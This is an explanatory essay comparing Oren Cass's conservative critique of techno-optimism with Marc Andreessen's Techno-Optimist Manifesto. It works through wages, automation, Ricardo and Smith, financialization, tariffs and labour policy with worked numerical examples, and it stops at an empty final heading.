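# Oren Cass's critique of techno-optimism and Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto

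## What Andreessen's manifesto argues and who Oren Cass is

Techno-optimism is the view that technological progress, left largely free, is the main source of human welfare, and that society should speed it up. Its best-known recent statement is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an essay of about 5,000 words that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted online on 16 October 2023. Oren Cass, the founder and chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, also wants technology to advance faster, but he criticises techno-optimism. He rejects what he calls market fundamentalism, the belief that free markets produce good social results without supporting rules and institutions.

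Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, co-founded Netscape, and is now a general partner of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He had made similar arguments in "It's Time to Build" (April 2020), where he complained that the United States could not produce enough tests and ventilators for the pandemic, and in "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023). The manifesto came out within a year of ChatGPT's release, as the British government prepared a summit on AI safety. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, James Pethokoukis asked why a busy investor would spend his time writing it. Andreessen answered that the press, officials, think tanks and activists were demoralising people who try to build. He thought most of the public likes technology well enough, so he aimed the essay at the elite. In the text he calls techno-optimism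 a material philosophy, not a political or utopian one. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

### From growth to wages

Andreessen argues that everything good follows from economic growth, and that a society that stops growing falls into zero-sum thinking and internal fighting. He says growth has only three sources: more people, more use of natural resources, and technology. Because developed countries are losing population and resource use has physical and political limits, he concludes that only technology can drive growth indefinitely. He suspects technology was always the real source, because it made the other two possible.

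Technology affects the economy through productivity, which here means output per hour of work. Andreessen defines it more loosely, as producing more each year with fewer inputs. When productivity rises, supply grows and prices fall. A lower price works like a pay rise for everyone who buys the product, and the workers and capital no longer needed to make it can move to something more valuable.

Andreessen relies on Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem to argue that markets should direct this process. Knowledge of what people want and what it costs to supply them is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and no central planner can collect it. Prices carry that information. A high price shows entrepreneurs where they can make money, and the new supply then brings the price down. Sellers who misjudge their customers either learn from it or go out of business. Andreessen also borrows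 the economist David Friedman's point that people do things for others out of love, for money or under force. He argues that money is the motive to rely on, because love does not extend to millions of strangers and societies have already tried force.

Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the techno-capital machine, a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Nick Land. In his account, markets fund a new technology, which makes goods cheaper and leaves buyers with money to spare. Since human wants have no limit, entrepreneurs invent new products to sell them and take on people and machines to make those products. The resulting wealth funds the next technology. As evidence, he cites 2019, when he says the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before. The wages are better evidence than the number of jobs, which tends to grow with the population whatever the technology.

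Andreessen argues that a properly free market guarantees high employment at any level of technology, even if machines become better than people at everything. He bases this on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or make 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write 5 reports or make 4 repairs. The machine is better at both, but it could write 10 reports in the time it takes to make one repair, while the person could write only 1.25 in the time they take to make one. The machine's owner therefore does best to keep it on reports and pay the person for repairs.

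The principle is sound, but it depends on machine time being scarce. An owner who could add another machine for almost nothing could assign it to repairs without losing any reports. Andreessen also hopes to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", and the closer we get to that, the less the principle protects anyone's job. Even when machine time is scarce, the principle shows only that the person has something to sell, not that it will earn them a good wage.

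To explain wages, Andreessen turns to marginal productivity, the extra output that one more worker adds. If a firm pays less than that, a rival can profit by hiring the worker away at a higher wage, and the bidding continues until pay matches output. Andreessen argues that technology raises output and therefore pay, and he says 300 years of history prove it. He told Pethokoukis that when he asks people what sets wages, they nearly always say it is whatever workers can pry away from the capitalists, an answer he considers Marxist. He and Cass disagree most here, because Cass holds that worker power, the ability of workers to bargain and to influence how their workplace is run, affects how much of the gain reaches them. Andreessen's theory also requires technology to raise the output that an additional worker adds, but a machine can raise average output per hour without doing so.

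The manifesto's best-known figure is that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the economic value it creates, a finding Andreessen credits to the economist William Nordhaus. The other 98% goes to society as what economists call social surplus, so Andreessen describes innovation in a market as "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". If the figure is right, inventors and their backers do not keep most of the benefit. But it doesn't measure the effect on wages, because "society" includes consumers, firms that use the technology and their shareholders as well as employees. A new machine could pass on 98% of its value while the people who work with it received very little.

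Andreessen sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that helps the poor, because markets create the wealth that pays for it. But he opposes a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work, which he says would "turn people into zoo animals to be farmed by the state". He writes that people are meant to be useful, productive and proud, and he values markets partly because they generate work. Cass would agree with much of this, as he too treats work as a good in itself. They disagree about what it takes to get good jobs.

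Andreessen told Pethokoukis that American productivity grew roughly twice as fast before about 1968 as it has since. He blames the slowdown on the precautionary principle, the idea that nobody should introduce a technology until they have proved it harmless. He argues that prices have fallen sharply where regulators have left innovators alone, but have soared in health care, education and housing. He pictures a future in which a wall-sized television costs a hundred dollars and a college degree costs a million. He fears that regulators will treat AI the same way, and in the manifesto he calls deaths that AI would have prevented had it not been delayed "a form of murder".

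### The defence, and Andreessen since 2023

Several journalists dismissed the manifesto as an apology for unrestrained capitalism. Lucas Ropek of Gizmodo called it a "hodgepodge of bad libertarian economics", citing as an example Andreessen's sentence about productivity driving growth, wages and new jobs. Pethokoukis (2023), in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, replied that the sentence is ordinary first-year economics. Pethokoukis had a stake in the argument because he had published his own techno-optimist book, *The Conservative Futurist*, two weeks before the manifesto, but his reasoning is standard. Each machine added to the same workforce raises output by less than the last, as does each worker added to the same machines. Lasting growth therefore has to come from better technology rather than more capital or labour. He also grants government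 a large role in funding the basic research that business neglects.

Pethokoukis presents the case as a chain: technology raises productivity, productivity raises growth, and growth in the long run raises incomes for everyone. Diminishing returns explain the first two links but not the third, which is about who receives the income. Cass disputes that third link. Both men cite Carl Benedikt Frey's *The Technology Trap*, Pethokoukis for the long centuries in which resistance to labour-replacing machines held growth back, and Cass for the harm that early factories did to workers.

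Andreessen has stood by the argument, but he now gives more attention to manufacturing. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) answered listeners' questions about the essay, and their firm released the recording again on 1 January 2026. In *Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale on Tariffs and Trade*, Andreessen and Lonsdale (2025) discussed whether AI and robots could revive American industry and how rural communities might share in the result. Andreessen connected the country's shift towards services with its urban-rural divide, a theme that Cass's readers would find familiar. In *Beyond P(doom)*, Andreessen and Girishankar (2026) covered industrial policy, meaning government action to strengthen chosen industries or kinds of investment. Andreessen again said that the main barriers to progress were regulation, policy choices and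 infrastructure, and that the largest economic effects of AI were still to come.

Andreessen called the panic over AI and jobs "totally off base" in the Lenny's Newsletter interview *Marc Andreessen*. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he declared that stories of AI job loss "are all fake" and predicted a jobs boom. Angelo (2026) reported in *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce* that he thinks companies blaming layoffs on AI had hired far too many people and now have a "silver bullet excuse" to let them go. That may well be true of some firms, but it fits poorly with the manifesto. If companies carried that many surplus staff for years, they were paying many people more than those people added, and market discipline was slow to correct it.

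Andreessen's partner David George addressed the question of who gains in a May 2026 essay for a16z, in which he called the AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy", as Fortune (2026) reported. George considers the possibility that AI makes a few people fantastically rich and leaves the rest behind. He answers that the rich would have to spend their money somewhere, and that their spending would create new service industries, as earlier productivity gains did, and raise median wages. This goes further than the manifesto, since it at least describes how money at the top could reach everyone else. But it depends entirely on demand for services, and George leaves it to the labour market to make the new jobs good ones.

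### Oren Cass

Cass came to economics through Republican politics. According to the Karsh Institute at the University of Virginia, he was still in law school when he became domestic policy director of Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign and edited its "jobs book". He joined the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, in 2015 and wrote more than 15 reports there. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, he called his path unconventional because he had skipped the summer fellowships and Hayek reading groups through which young conservatives usually enter policy work. He said he had always thought of himself as a conservative but could not always see what his conservatism had to do with market fundamentalism.

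*The Once and Future Worker* (2018) made Cass widely known. Its thesis, which he calls his "working hypothesis", centres on a labour market in which workers can support strong families, according to the Claremont Review of Books. Simon & Schuster's author page, *Oren Cass*, quotes praise from both parties, including from J.D. Vance, later the vice president, and Jason Furman, formerly Barack Obama's chief economist. Cass defended technology at the time, writing in the Los Angeles Times' *If the robots are coming for your jobs, it's to help you* (2018) that bad choices had created the country's employment problems and that technology was "part of the solution, not the problem".

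Oren Cass founded American Compass in 2020. Its stated mission is to restore an economic consensus that stresses family, community and industry. It calls its approach conservative economics and treats markets as a means to those ends. The group criticizes an older Republican formula, which HSG Focus, the magazine of the University of St. Gallen, sums up as market liberalism plus social conservatism. Cass edited *The New Conservatives* (2025), which presents the group's alternative on subjects including trade, immigration, labour and technology. He discussed it in the *Oren Cass* episode of the podcast The Realignment.

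### Conservative answers to the manifesto

Some conservatives did answer Andreessen directly. *The False Promise of the Techno-Optimist*, in the Claremont Institute's *The American Mind*, objects that he never defines "technology" and that he passes over its darker products, such as nuclear missiles and addictive apps. Its main economic objection is that the internet, the microchip and nuclear power grew out of research that the federal government paid for, often decades before anyone could profit from it. It takes this point from an essay by Wells King, a former research director of American Compass, which is the organisation's closest connection to the debate. This objection about federal funding weakens Andreessen's portrayal of entrepreneurs as the source of new technology more than it weakens his case for markets, because he includes basic research among the things that market wealth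 pays for.

Levin (2024), in *For Whom Shall We Build?*, is friendlier but raises a more fundamental objection. Yuval Levin, a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute and another admirer of Cass's 2018 book, welcomes the call to build but disputes the main premise of the growth argument. He argues that technology cannot sustain growth over generations if the number of workers and customers keeps shrinking. Andreessen expects abundance to produce more people, but Levin thinks a society must first want children, and that it builds for the future because it cares who will live there. Families and communities therefore come before technology, and on rare occasions they may require slowing it down. The manifesto partly supports Levin's argument. Andreessen calls people "the ultimate resource" because they have the ideas, which makes it hard to count technology as a source of growth independent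 of population. More recently, in the Lenny's Newsletter interview, he has replied that AI has arrived in time to make up for demographic collapse.

In a commentary for American Compass during the 2024 election campaign, Cass called Andreessen's "It's Time to Build" a powerful manifesto and an excellent example of how technologists can contribute to politics. He wanted investors and entrepreneurs in the coalition. But he wrote that Wall Street had long steered Republicans towards market fundamentalism, and warned that replacing this with Silicon Valley's "techno-libertarianism" would not make the coalition stronger. The strain persisted after Donald Trump won. A columnist in The Japan Times (2025), who had interviewed Andreessen and then the populist Steve Bannon, found surface unity with profound philosophical tensions underneath. Cass and Andreessen's firm kept talking, and in *Oren Cass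 & Noah Smith Debate the True Impact of Tariffs*, Cass, Torenberg and Smith (2025) argued about trade on the firm's show.

Cass criticizes techno-optimism as a doctrine, and a search of American Compass, its magazine *Commonplace* and his newsletter *Understanding America* found no reply by him to Andreessen's 2023 manifesto. In his fullest critique, the September 2025 American Compass essay "Two Cheers for Automation," he attacks the "blind embrace of progress" that he associates with techno-optimism, but doesn't mention Andreessen or the manifesto.

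## Why Cass says new technology does not enrich workers by itself

Cass starts his American Compass essay by defining technology as what lets the same amount of labour produce more. Wages cannot keep rising unless output per hour rises too, because firms cannot keep paying people more than they produce. He therefore regards opposition to technology as self-defeating, since workers who block it give up gains they might have shared. But he holds that productivity growth is necessary but not sufficient for higher wages. Somebody also has to buy the extra output, and workers need some way to claim part of the proceeds.

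Cass writes that the "blind embrace of progress" he attacks can leave workers worse off, "making stubborn opposition rational by comparison". A worker who expects a machine to take his job and give him no share of the gains has little to lose by fighting it. If Cass is right, optimists who ignore how the gains are divided help create the resistance they complain about. American Compass' *Conservative Economics* applies the same formula to markets, calling them "necessary but not sufficient" to the economy's proper ends.

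### The widget factory

Cass illustrates the point with an imaginary Worker Augmentation Module, or WAM, which halves the time it takes to make a widget. A factory that needed two shifts to make 10,000 widgets a day now needs one. He notes that if we imagine the WAM as a robotic arm, we call it automation and expect half the workers to go, but if we imagine it as a 30-minute training exercise, we call it skill enhancement and expect the factory to make 20,000 widgets a day. Output per hour doubles either way. Cass doesn't mention that the difference matters for pay, because a trained worker can take the skill to another employer and ask for more money, while the arm stays with the firm.

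Cass gives no wages or prices, so suppose the factory pays 100 workers $200 a day each, spends $2 a widget on materials and sells each widget for $5. Suppose also that the WAM costs $40 a day for each worker who uses it.

| Per day | Before the WAM | Halve the workforce | Double output, price stays at $5 | Double output, price falls to $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
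| Widgets | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Sales | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Materials | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Wages | $20,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of the WAM | $0 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Profit | $10,000 | $18,000 | $36,000 | $16,000 |

If the firm lays off 50 people, it saves $10,000 a day in wages and pays $2,000 of that to the WAM's maker. It may keep the other $8,000 as profit. Competition may instead force it to cut its price by 80 cents, so the money goes to customers. Or the 50 remaining workers may bargain for all of it, raising their pay from $200 to $360 a day. A WAM maker with a patent and no rivals could charge $200 per worker and take the whole saving. Cass adds that if the equipment comes from China, the work of building it goes there too.

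If the firm doubles its output, everyone keeps their job. But it will probably have to lower its price to sell twice as many widgets, and if the price falls below $4.10, it earns more by laying off half its staff. The decision depends on how many more widgets people will buy when they get cheaper, which has nothing to do with how the machine works. Even if the firm expands, the workers in this example still earn $200 a day.

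Andreessen expects demand and competition to turn the saving into cheaper widgets and new jobs. But demand for widgets alone is unlikely to save the factory's own jobs. Labour made up only $2 of the $5 price, so passing on the entire saving cuts the price by 16%, and sales would have to double in response to save those jobs. Most of the 50 therefore need new jobs elsewhere. Those jobs appear only if customers spend the money they save on things made in the same country, and they help a former widget maker only if he can do the work and get to it. David George writes in an essay for a16z that after spreadsheets arrived, America lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. That net gain doesn't show what happened to the bookkeepers.

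For wages to follow productivity, as Andreessen expects, employers must also compete for the same workers, and workers must be free to move. Even then, a 51st worker adds nothing to the factory's income if it can sell only 10,000 widgets, although average output per worker has doubled.

*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning 2019) provides the best theoretical support for Andreessen's side. It shows that under plausible assumptions new technology is unlikely to lower everyone's wages. The technology will raise the average wage if investment goods, such as machines, get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they appear to have done in the data. The usual reasoning is that competition drives the return on cheap machines back down to its normal level, and the rest of the gain goes to labour. An earlier version (Caselli and Manning 2017) also required that the technology not weaken market competition.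 The result is a serious problem for the view that automation must impoverish workers as a whole, but Cass doesn't hold that view, and the average wage can rise while many people's pay falls.

### From the cotton mills to Ford

Cass's main historical evidence is the Industrial Revolution. In its early years, he writes, productivity rose extraordinarily while the height and life expectancy of ordinary people declined. Later generations gained enormously from the same kind of machinery. He concludes that the early harm came from a political and economic order that treated workers as expendable and gave them little power.

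Cass takes a case from Carl Benedikt Frey's *The Technology Trap*. Early textile machines reduced the need for physical strength, so mill owners hired children, who came to make up half of all textile workers. Many of the children were pauper apprentices who lived far from their families and often worked without wages, and adults had to compete with them. Cass says industry installed steam power and larger machines only after Parliament regulated labour, and that this created good jobs for the adults who ran them. The order of events fits his argument but does not prove it, because steam engines were also becoming cheaper to run.

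Cotton weavers are a cleaner test. The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of Britain's largest industries. According to a summary of their work by MIT's Stone Center (2026), weavers first benefited when spinning machines made yarn cheap, then lost pay and working conditions when factories adopted power looms. The later losses support Cass, but the full history counts against his statement that the effects are "almost never inherent to the technology itself". Weavers had little political power throughout, yet they gained from a machine that supplied their trade and suffered from one that replaced it. Acemoglu and Johnson give weight to both technology and worker power. They argue that automation raises wages only when it comes with new tasks or enough hiring in related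 work, and *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* adds that wages are unlikely to rise when workers cannot push for their share.

Cass reads the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in the 1810s, as workers who had no other power to push for fair wages and better conditions. He says they were not protesting against technology, since the machines had been in use for years and many of the protesters were expert at running them. This describes the stocking-knitters of Nottinghamshire well, but it fits the wool-croppers of Yorkshire less well, because they objected to the shearing frames that did their work for them.

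His happier example is Henry Ford, who in 1914 doubled pay to $5 a day, partly, Cass says, so that his workers could afford his cars. Higher incomes raise demand, which lets a firm use its productivity to make more rather than to employ fewer people. That can work for a whole economy, but not for one company, whose employees buy very few of its products. Ford's more practical reason was that his workers kept quitting. The example still supports Cass's argument if worker power includes the power to leave, but it also supports Andreessen's, because Ford raised wages out of self-interest, with no union in his plants.

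Cass thinks the cycle worked in American manufacturing in the mid-twentieth century, when union membership peaked. Productivity grew fast and output grew faster, so employment and wages rose. This is partly arithmetic. A factory whose productivity rises 3% a year needs about 1% more labour if its output rises 4%, and about 3% less if its output stays flat. Cass blames the later loss of factory jobs on stalled output, which he attributes to cheap imports and weak investment. The arithmetic doesn't explain why output stalled or show whether strong unions helped it grow earlier.

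Cass comes surprisingly close to Andreessen when he explains inequality. He denies that people at the top have taken more than their fair share. Drawing on Scott Winship of the American Enterprise Institute, he says their pay grew faster because finance, law and software offered more chances to raise productivity than other work. On this account, everyone else's main problem is too little productivity growth in their own jobs, and bargaining power matters less.

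### Ricardo changes his mind

Classical economists also disagreed about machinery, and David Ricardo changed his mind about it. Chris Griswold, the policy director of American Compass, opens with Ricardo in his foreword to the group's collection containing Cass's essay. In 1819 Ricardo told Parliament that machinery could not reduce employment. He believed that a capitalist who needed fewer stocking-makers would still have the money he used to pay them, and would hire people to make something else. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main work admitting that substituting machinery for labour is "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

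In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo imagines a capitalist with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to spend on wages. His workers produce £15,000 of food and other necessaries each year, of which he consumes £2,000 as profit and keeps the rest for the next year's wages. Then he sets half the men to building a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and £7,500 of necessaries, which leaves £5,500 for wages after he takes his usual profit. He is as rich as before. As long as he still makes £2,000 a year from the machine, he has no reason to care that he employs less than half as much labour.

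Griswold concludes that a capitalist can keep up his profits without finding other work for the people he no longer needs. That is fair, but Cass worries about a different mechanism. In Ricardo's, the money for wages has gone into the machine, and weak unions and impatient shareholders play no part. Ricardo also added caveats that Griswold leaves out. He said he had assumed a sudden invention, whereas real ones arrive gradually and mostly draw on new savings. He expected cheaper goods to produce further savings, which would soon restore the demand for labour. And he warned against discouraging machinery, because the owners would then send their capital abroad and it would employ nobody at home.

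Ricardo evidently did not think that comparative advantage, the principle Andreessen borrows from him, guaranteed high employment.

### Smith and the investor who stays at home

Cass draws on Adam Smith to argue that capitalism depends on certain conditions. Smith wrote that when profits are nearly equal, an investor naturally prefers to use his capital in the way that best supports domestic industry and employs the most people in his own country. Cass argues that the invisible hand turns private gain into public benefit only under those conditions. If the most profitable strategy is to employ as few people as possible, he says, nobody should expect prosperity to follow. In American Compass' *A journey to the center of the neoliberal dogma*, he says that owners need more productive workers to earn more and workers need the owners' capital, but an owner who can move production to Shenzhen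 no longer needs the worker in Ohio.

Cass has some grounds to complain about how others have used Smith. In *In Search of the Invisible Hand* (2025), written for the International Monetary Fund's magazine F&D, he accuses Paul Samuelson's famous textbook of cutting the words about domestic industry from Smith's sentence without marking the cut with an ellipsis. The charge comes from Schlefer's *Adam Smith did not mean what he is often made to say* (1998), and Meeropol's *Another Distortion of Adam Smith* (2004) made a similar one. Equitable Growth's post *Must-read* also argues that Smith's passage means something narrower than "markets are good" and relies on merchants' preference for domestic industry.

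The full text, though, supports much less than Cass takes from it. In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations*, Smith was arguing against restrictions on imports. He thought investors kept their capital close to home because they could watch over it and knew the local laws, and he took this as a reason to leave them alone. In the next paragraph, he wrote that a statesman who tried to direct private capital would assume an authority that nobody could safely hold. The public benefit in the famous sentence is the value of what the country produces, not the number of people it employs. Smith allowed exceptions, including protection for industries that national defence requires, and he wanted governments to remove long-standing tariffs slowly where many jobs depended on them. But his remedy for displaced workers was to abolish the rules that kept them out of other trades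 and towns.

Donald Boudreaux, an economist at George Mason University, has attacked Cass's reading of Adam Smith's "invisible hand" for years. In Cafe Hayek's *Oren Cass Continues to Misconstrue Adam Smith* (2024), he points out that Smith wrote "in many other cases" just before the phrase, which shows that Smith did not confine the idea to investment at home. Cafe Hayek's *On Smith's Use in the Wealth of Nations of Invisible Hand* (2022) explains Smith's remark about domestic industry as a reply to mercantilists, who feared that home industry would run short of capital without tariffs. In Law & Liberty's *Misreading Adam Smith*, Daniel Klein writes that Smith discussed foreign investment at length and often approved of it. Peter Minowitz had already rejected another scholar's similarly narrow reading in *Adam Smith's Invisible Hands*.

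They are right about Smith, who thought investors would keep preferring to invest at home without intervention. Ricardo gives Cass more support. In a passage Cass quotes, Ricardo says he would be sorry to see a weakening of the feelings that keep men of property investing in their own country.

Stan Veuger of the American Enterprise Institute objected on different grounds, arguing on the American Compass website that none of this matters much because economists now defend markets with mathematical proofs. They state the assumptions of those proofs openly and have spent decades studying what happens when the assumptions fail. Veuger also notes that investors still favour their home countries, and that foreigners own far more in the United States than Americans own abroad. The last point is weaker than it looks, because a foreigner can buy a government bond or an existing office block without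 building a factory. Veuger is right that the argument has to stand without Smith, but it can, because the widget example shows that the most profitable choice need not be the one that employs or pays people best.

### Why Cass blames financialization

New technology always lets a firm either produce more or employ fewer people. Cass thinks American firms now lean towards employing fewer, which he considers the wrong choice. He blames financialization, the growing tendency to run companies as assets that yield cash for shareholders, at the expense of long-term investment. In his view, managers have come to treat shrinking the workforce as an achievement in itself. He cites a July 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Wells Fargo had celebrated 20 straight quarters of falling employment and that Verizon's chief executive had called the company "very, very good" on headcount, saying "it's going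 down all the time". Cass says such news used to be a sign of distress or bad management.

Suppose, for example, that doubling the widget factory's output would bring in only $16,000 a day at first, while the firm looked for customers, but $36,000 a few years later. A patient owner would expand, but a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit would lay off half the staff and take the $18,000.

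In the F&D article, Cass extends his complaint from managers to investors. He writes that talented people can earn more by trading assets in circles than by investing in production, and that capital goes to software that might reach millions of users with just a few employees. He doesn't name venture capital firms, but the description fits what many of them hope to fund. In his foreword to American Compass' *Rebuilding American Capitalism* (2023), he writes that investment stalled so badly that the corporate sector as a whole became a net lender, returning money to financial markets faster than it raised it to invest.

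Cass's headcount examples are weaker than his general argument. The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets from 2018 until June 2025 after a scandal over fake accounts, so the bank could not grow in the ordinary way for nearly all of those 20 quarters. Shareholders can also invest the money a company returns to them in a better company. To show that financialization harms workers, Cass needs evidence that the cash ends up in less productive uses, and two executives' remarks about staff numbers don't show that.

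Financialization is the newest part of his case. His 2018 Los Angeles Times article used a simpler widget factory, in which ten workers make ten widgets a day until their productivity doubles and five can make all ten. He asked whether anyone would say that training "destroys" jobs, and he called rising productivity a prerequisite for higher wages. He also wrote that rising productivity was "good for workers, regardless of its cause", which is hard to reconcile with his later warning about a blind embrace of progress. In 2018 he blamed trade, immigration, education and environmental rules, but not shareholders.

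In both pieces, his argument relies on change being slow. Cass calculates that if AI let half of today's workers produce everything the economy now produces, but took 25 years to do it, productivity would grow by only 2.8% a year. He conceded in 2018 that automation could in theory make workers redundant faster than new roles appeared. In 2025 he acknowledged that technology might become a threat to workers if AI brought growth of 10% a year, the test proposed by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

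## What Cass would have government and unions do about technology

Cass's remedies follow from his view of what an economy is for. American Compass says an economy should raise consumption, expand national productive capacity, preserve the country's institutions and support families. A machine that makes goods cheaper helps raise consumption, but it may set back the other three goals if it closes a town's main employer.

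These goals also change what counts as prosperity. American Compass calculates that a typical male worker could buy the middle-class essentials for a family of four with 40 weeks' pay in 1985, but needed 62 weeks in 2022. The calculation uses one earner's pay, so it measures whether a single wage can support a family, not how much families consume.

### Why cash can't replace a job

Griswold applies this view to AI in his foreword to American Compass's *For Whom the Machine Toils* (2025), the collection that includes Cass's essay. Some technologists expect machines to make work obsolete and a universal basic income to provide for everyone. Griswold replies that this repeats a mistake made about globalization, the belief that destroying dignified jobs is fine as long as somebody compensates the workers. He quotes the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi, who argues, following George Orwell, that people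 need to be useful, that those who live without working are often miserable, and that even rich people usually choose to work.

Al-Gharbi's examples come from societies where most adults have jobs and people without one may feel ashamed or isolated, so they don't show how people would live if nobody needed to work. The practical objection to compensation is stronger. In American Compass' *What AI Might Mean For Workers*, a discussion from the same collection, the labour-market analyst Matt Sigelman says economists want to compensate the losers from trade and technology out of the overall gains, but that this "hasn't worked out well in practice". He suggests long-term wage insurance for people who have to take worse-paid jobs, though he admits it has no track record.

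Cass and Andreessen both reject a basic income, but Cass supports some public money for low earners. In *The Once and Future Worker* he proposed a wage subsidy, which people would receive only if they worked. The subsidy would help only while employers still wanted to hire. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in the discussion that society might have to consider taxing automation or subsidising displaced workers if each dollar spent on AI brought in $100 of revenue with almost no human involvement. Griswold's claim that "work will always matter" is about what people need, and employers may not pay for that work.

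Vice President JD Vance presented the same idea to technology investors on 18 March 2025, in the opening keynote at Andreessen Horowitz's American Dynamism Summit, according to a press pool report from the American Presidency Project (2025). He said in *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (2025) that whether people greet new technology with excitement or trepidation "depends on the purpose of our economic system in the first place". He recalled telling a technology executive at a Silicon Valley dinner that people who lost their jobs would lose something dignified even if somebody replaced their income. The executive expected "digital, fully immersive gaming" to give them a new purpose.

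Vance called himself a proud member of both the populist and techno-optimist tribes. He praised "Marc's manifesto from a few years ago about America", probably meaning "It's Time to Build", since he immediately called Americans a nation of builders.

Vance argued that technology raises the value of labour, and said that cash machines had made bank tellers more productive and better paid. Marty Manley, a former union organiser and Labor Department official, writes in an essay for American Compass that the number of tellers rose from about 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010 because banks opened more branches, but then fell to about 347,000 by 2024 as customers moved to banking apps.

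Vance's plan was tax cuts, deregulation, cheap energy, tariffs and immigration enforcement. He left out worker organisations, although as a senator in 2024 he had sponsored a bill to make one kind easier to form. Investors heard the parts of Cass's programme that limit their access to foreign labour, but not the parts that would give their employees more power.

### Making cheap labour hard to get

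Tariffs discourage firms from moving production abroad, and immigration limits stop them from bringing in cheap workers. Cass argues in his American Compass essay that, with both in place, a firm that wants to grow must train the people already in the country or buy machines that make them more productive. He regards a labour shortage as a market signal that profits depend on creating better jobs. American farms have instead turned to seasonal workers from abroad. In 2023 they brought in over 300,000 people on H-2A visas, at least six times as many as in 2005. Vance calls cheap labour a "drug" that keeps firms from innovating. He noted that higher wages at McDonald's mean more ordering kiosks, and welcomed that kind of innovation without saying whether he favours a higher minimum wage.

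Suppose a machine costs a farm $36,000 a year and does the work of one picker. At a wage of $30,000, the farm keeps the picker. If immigration limits raise the wage to $40,000, the farm buys the machine, or perhaps stops growing the crop. If it buys the machine, the policy has steered technology as Cass intends, but the picker has lost a job. The picker gains only if other employers are also short of workers and will pay as much.

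Cass says that employment regulation can rule out "low road" strategies, in which firms hold down costs by relying on workers they can easily exploit. Manley's American Compass essay proposes wage boards, on which workers, employers and the state would set pay, hours and training for a whole industry. Since every firm would face the same rules, none could undercut the others on wages, and managers would have to compete by running the business better.

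Griswold summarises a historical warning from two other contributors to the collection, Daniel Kishi and Paul Cupp. Some American states kept wages low to attract factories in the late twentieth century, but productivity did not rise as a result, and firms later moved to countries where labour was cheaper still. A wage floor on its own would give firms more reason to move abroad, so Cass's labour rules depend on his trade policy.

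### The tariff dispute

Tariffs also raise the price of machines. If the farm imports its machine and a 25% tariff raises the annual cost from $36,000 to $45,000, the farm will go back to hiring a picker at $40,000. Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, notes that industrial supplies, capital goods and vehicle engines and parts made up 54% to 56% of American imports in every quarter of 2023 and 2024. He concludes that tariffs tax investment, which makes domestic manufacturers less competitive and reduces their demand for workers.

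Cass answered this objection in April 2025, in a passage the economics writer Noah Smith quotes in Noahpinion's *The pundit's dilemma*. Cass accepts that a tariff on components matters when an American firm competes with a German one in export markets. But he thinks American manufacturers should first aim to supply their own country, because the United States has a trade deficit of about $1 trillion. Smith calls this "obviously wrong", because a car factory in Kentucky pays the same for its parts whether it sells the cars in Dallas or Dubai.

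Cass has a better case than Smith allows. Suppose imported and American cars both sell for $30,000, and the Kentucky factory puts $15,000 of imported parts into each car. A 10% tariff on everything raises the price of an imported car to $33,000 and the cost of the factory's parts by $1,500. The factory can charge up to $3,000 more at home, which leaves it up to $1,500 better off on each car it sells there, but it is $1,500 worse off on each car it exports. If the tariff on parts is 25% and the tariff on cars stays at 10%, the parts cost $3,750 more and the factory is worse off at home as well. Cass's argument works only if tariffs on parts and machines stay low relative to tariffs on finished goods.

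Car buyers pay more in either case. A National Review reply to Cass noted that economists who studied the 2018 tariffs found little evidence that foreign exporters had lowered their prices to offset them. Smith adds that Americans will buy fewer goods when prices rise and spend more on services, so domestic factories are unlikely to gain the whole $1 trillion. Lost exports would also reduce the factories' scale and so raise their costs. Smith also cites layoffs at Volvo and Cleveland-Cliffs and falling investment plans, but he was writing within weeks of the April tariffs, before any firm could have built a factory in response.

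Cass and Smith discussed their disagreement on the a16z show in August 2025, where Cass and colleagues also talked about the role of allies and the figures on manufacturing jobs, investment and output. Both men want the government to help rebuild industry. Smith had welcomed the Biden administration's subsidies for chip factories and green energy, and he would rather promote exports than block imports.

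Cass also objects to the economic theory behind free trade. In a New York Times article quoted in Econbrowser's *When Econ 101 Isn't Enough*, he says economists' most basic mistake is to keep relying on comparative advantage, which works "great in the classroom". Andreessen's promise of high employment rests on the same principle. American Compass has continued to defend tariffs, maintaining after the 2026 midterm elections, based on manufacturing data and voters' views, that "tariffs weren't the problem".

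### Unions, boardrooms and the docks

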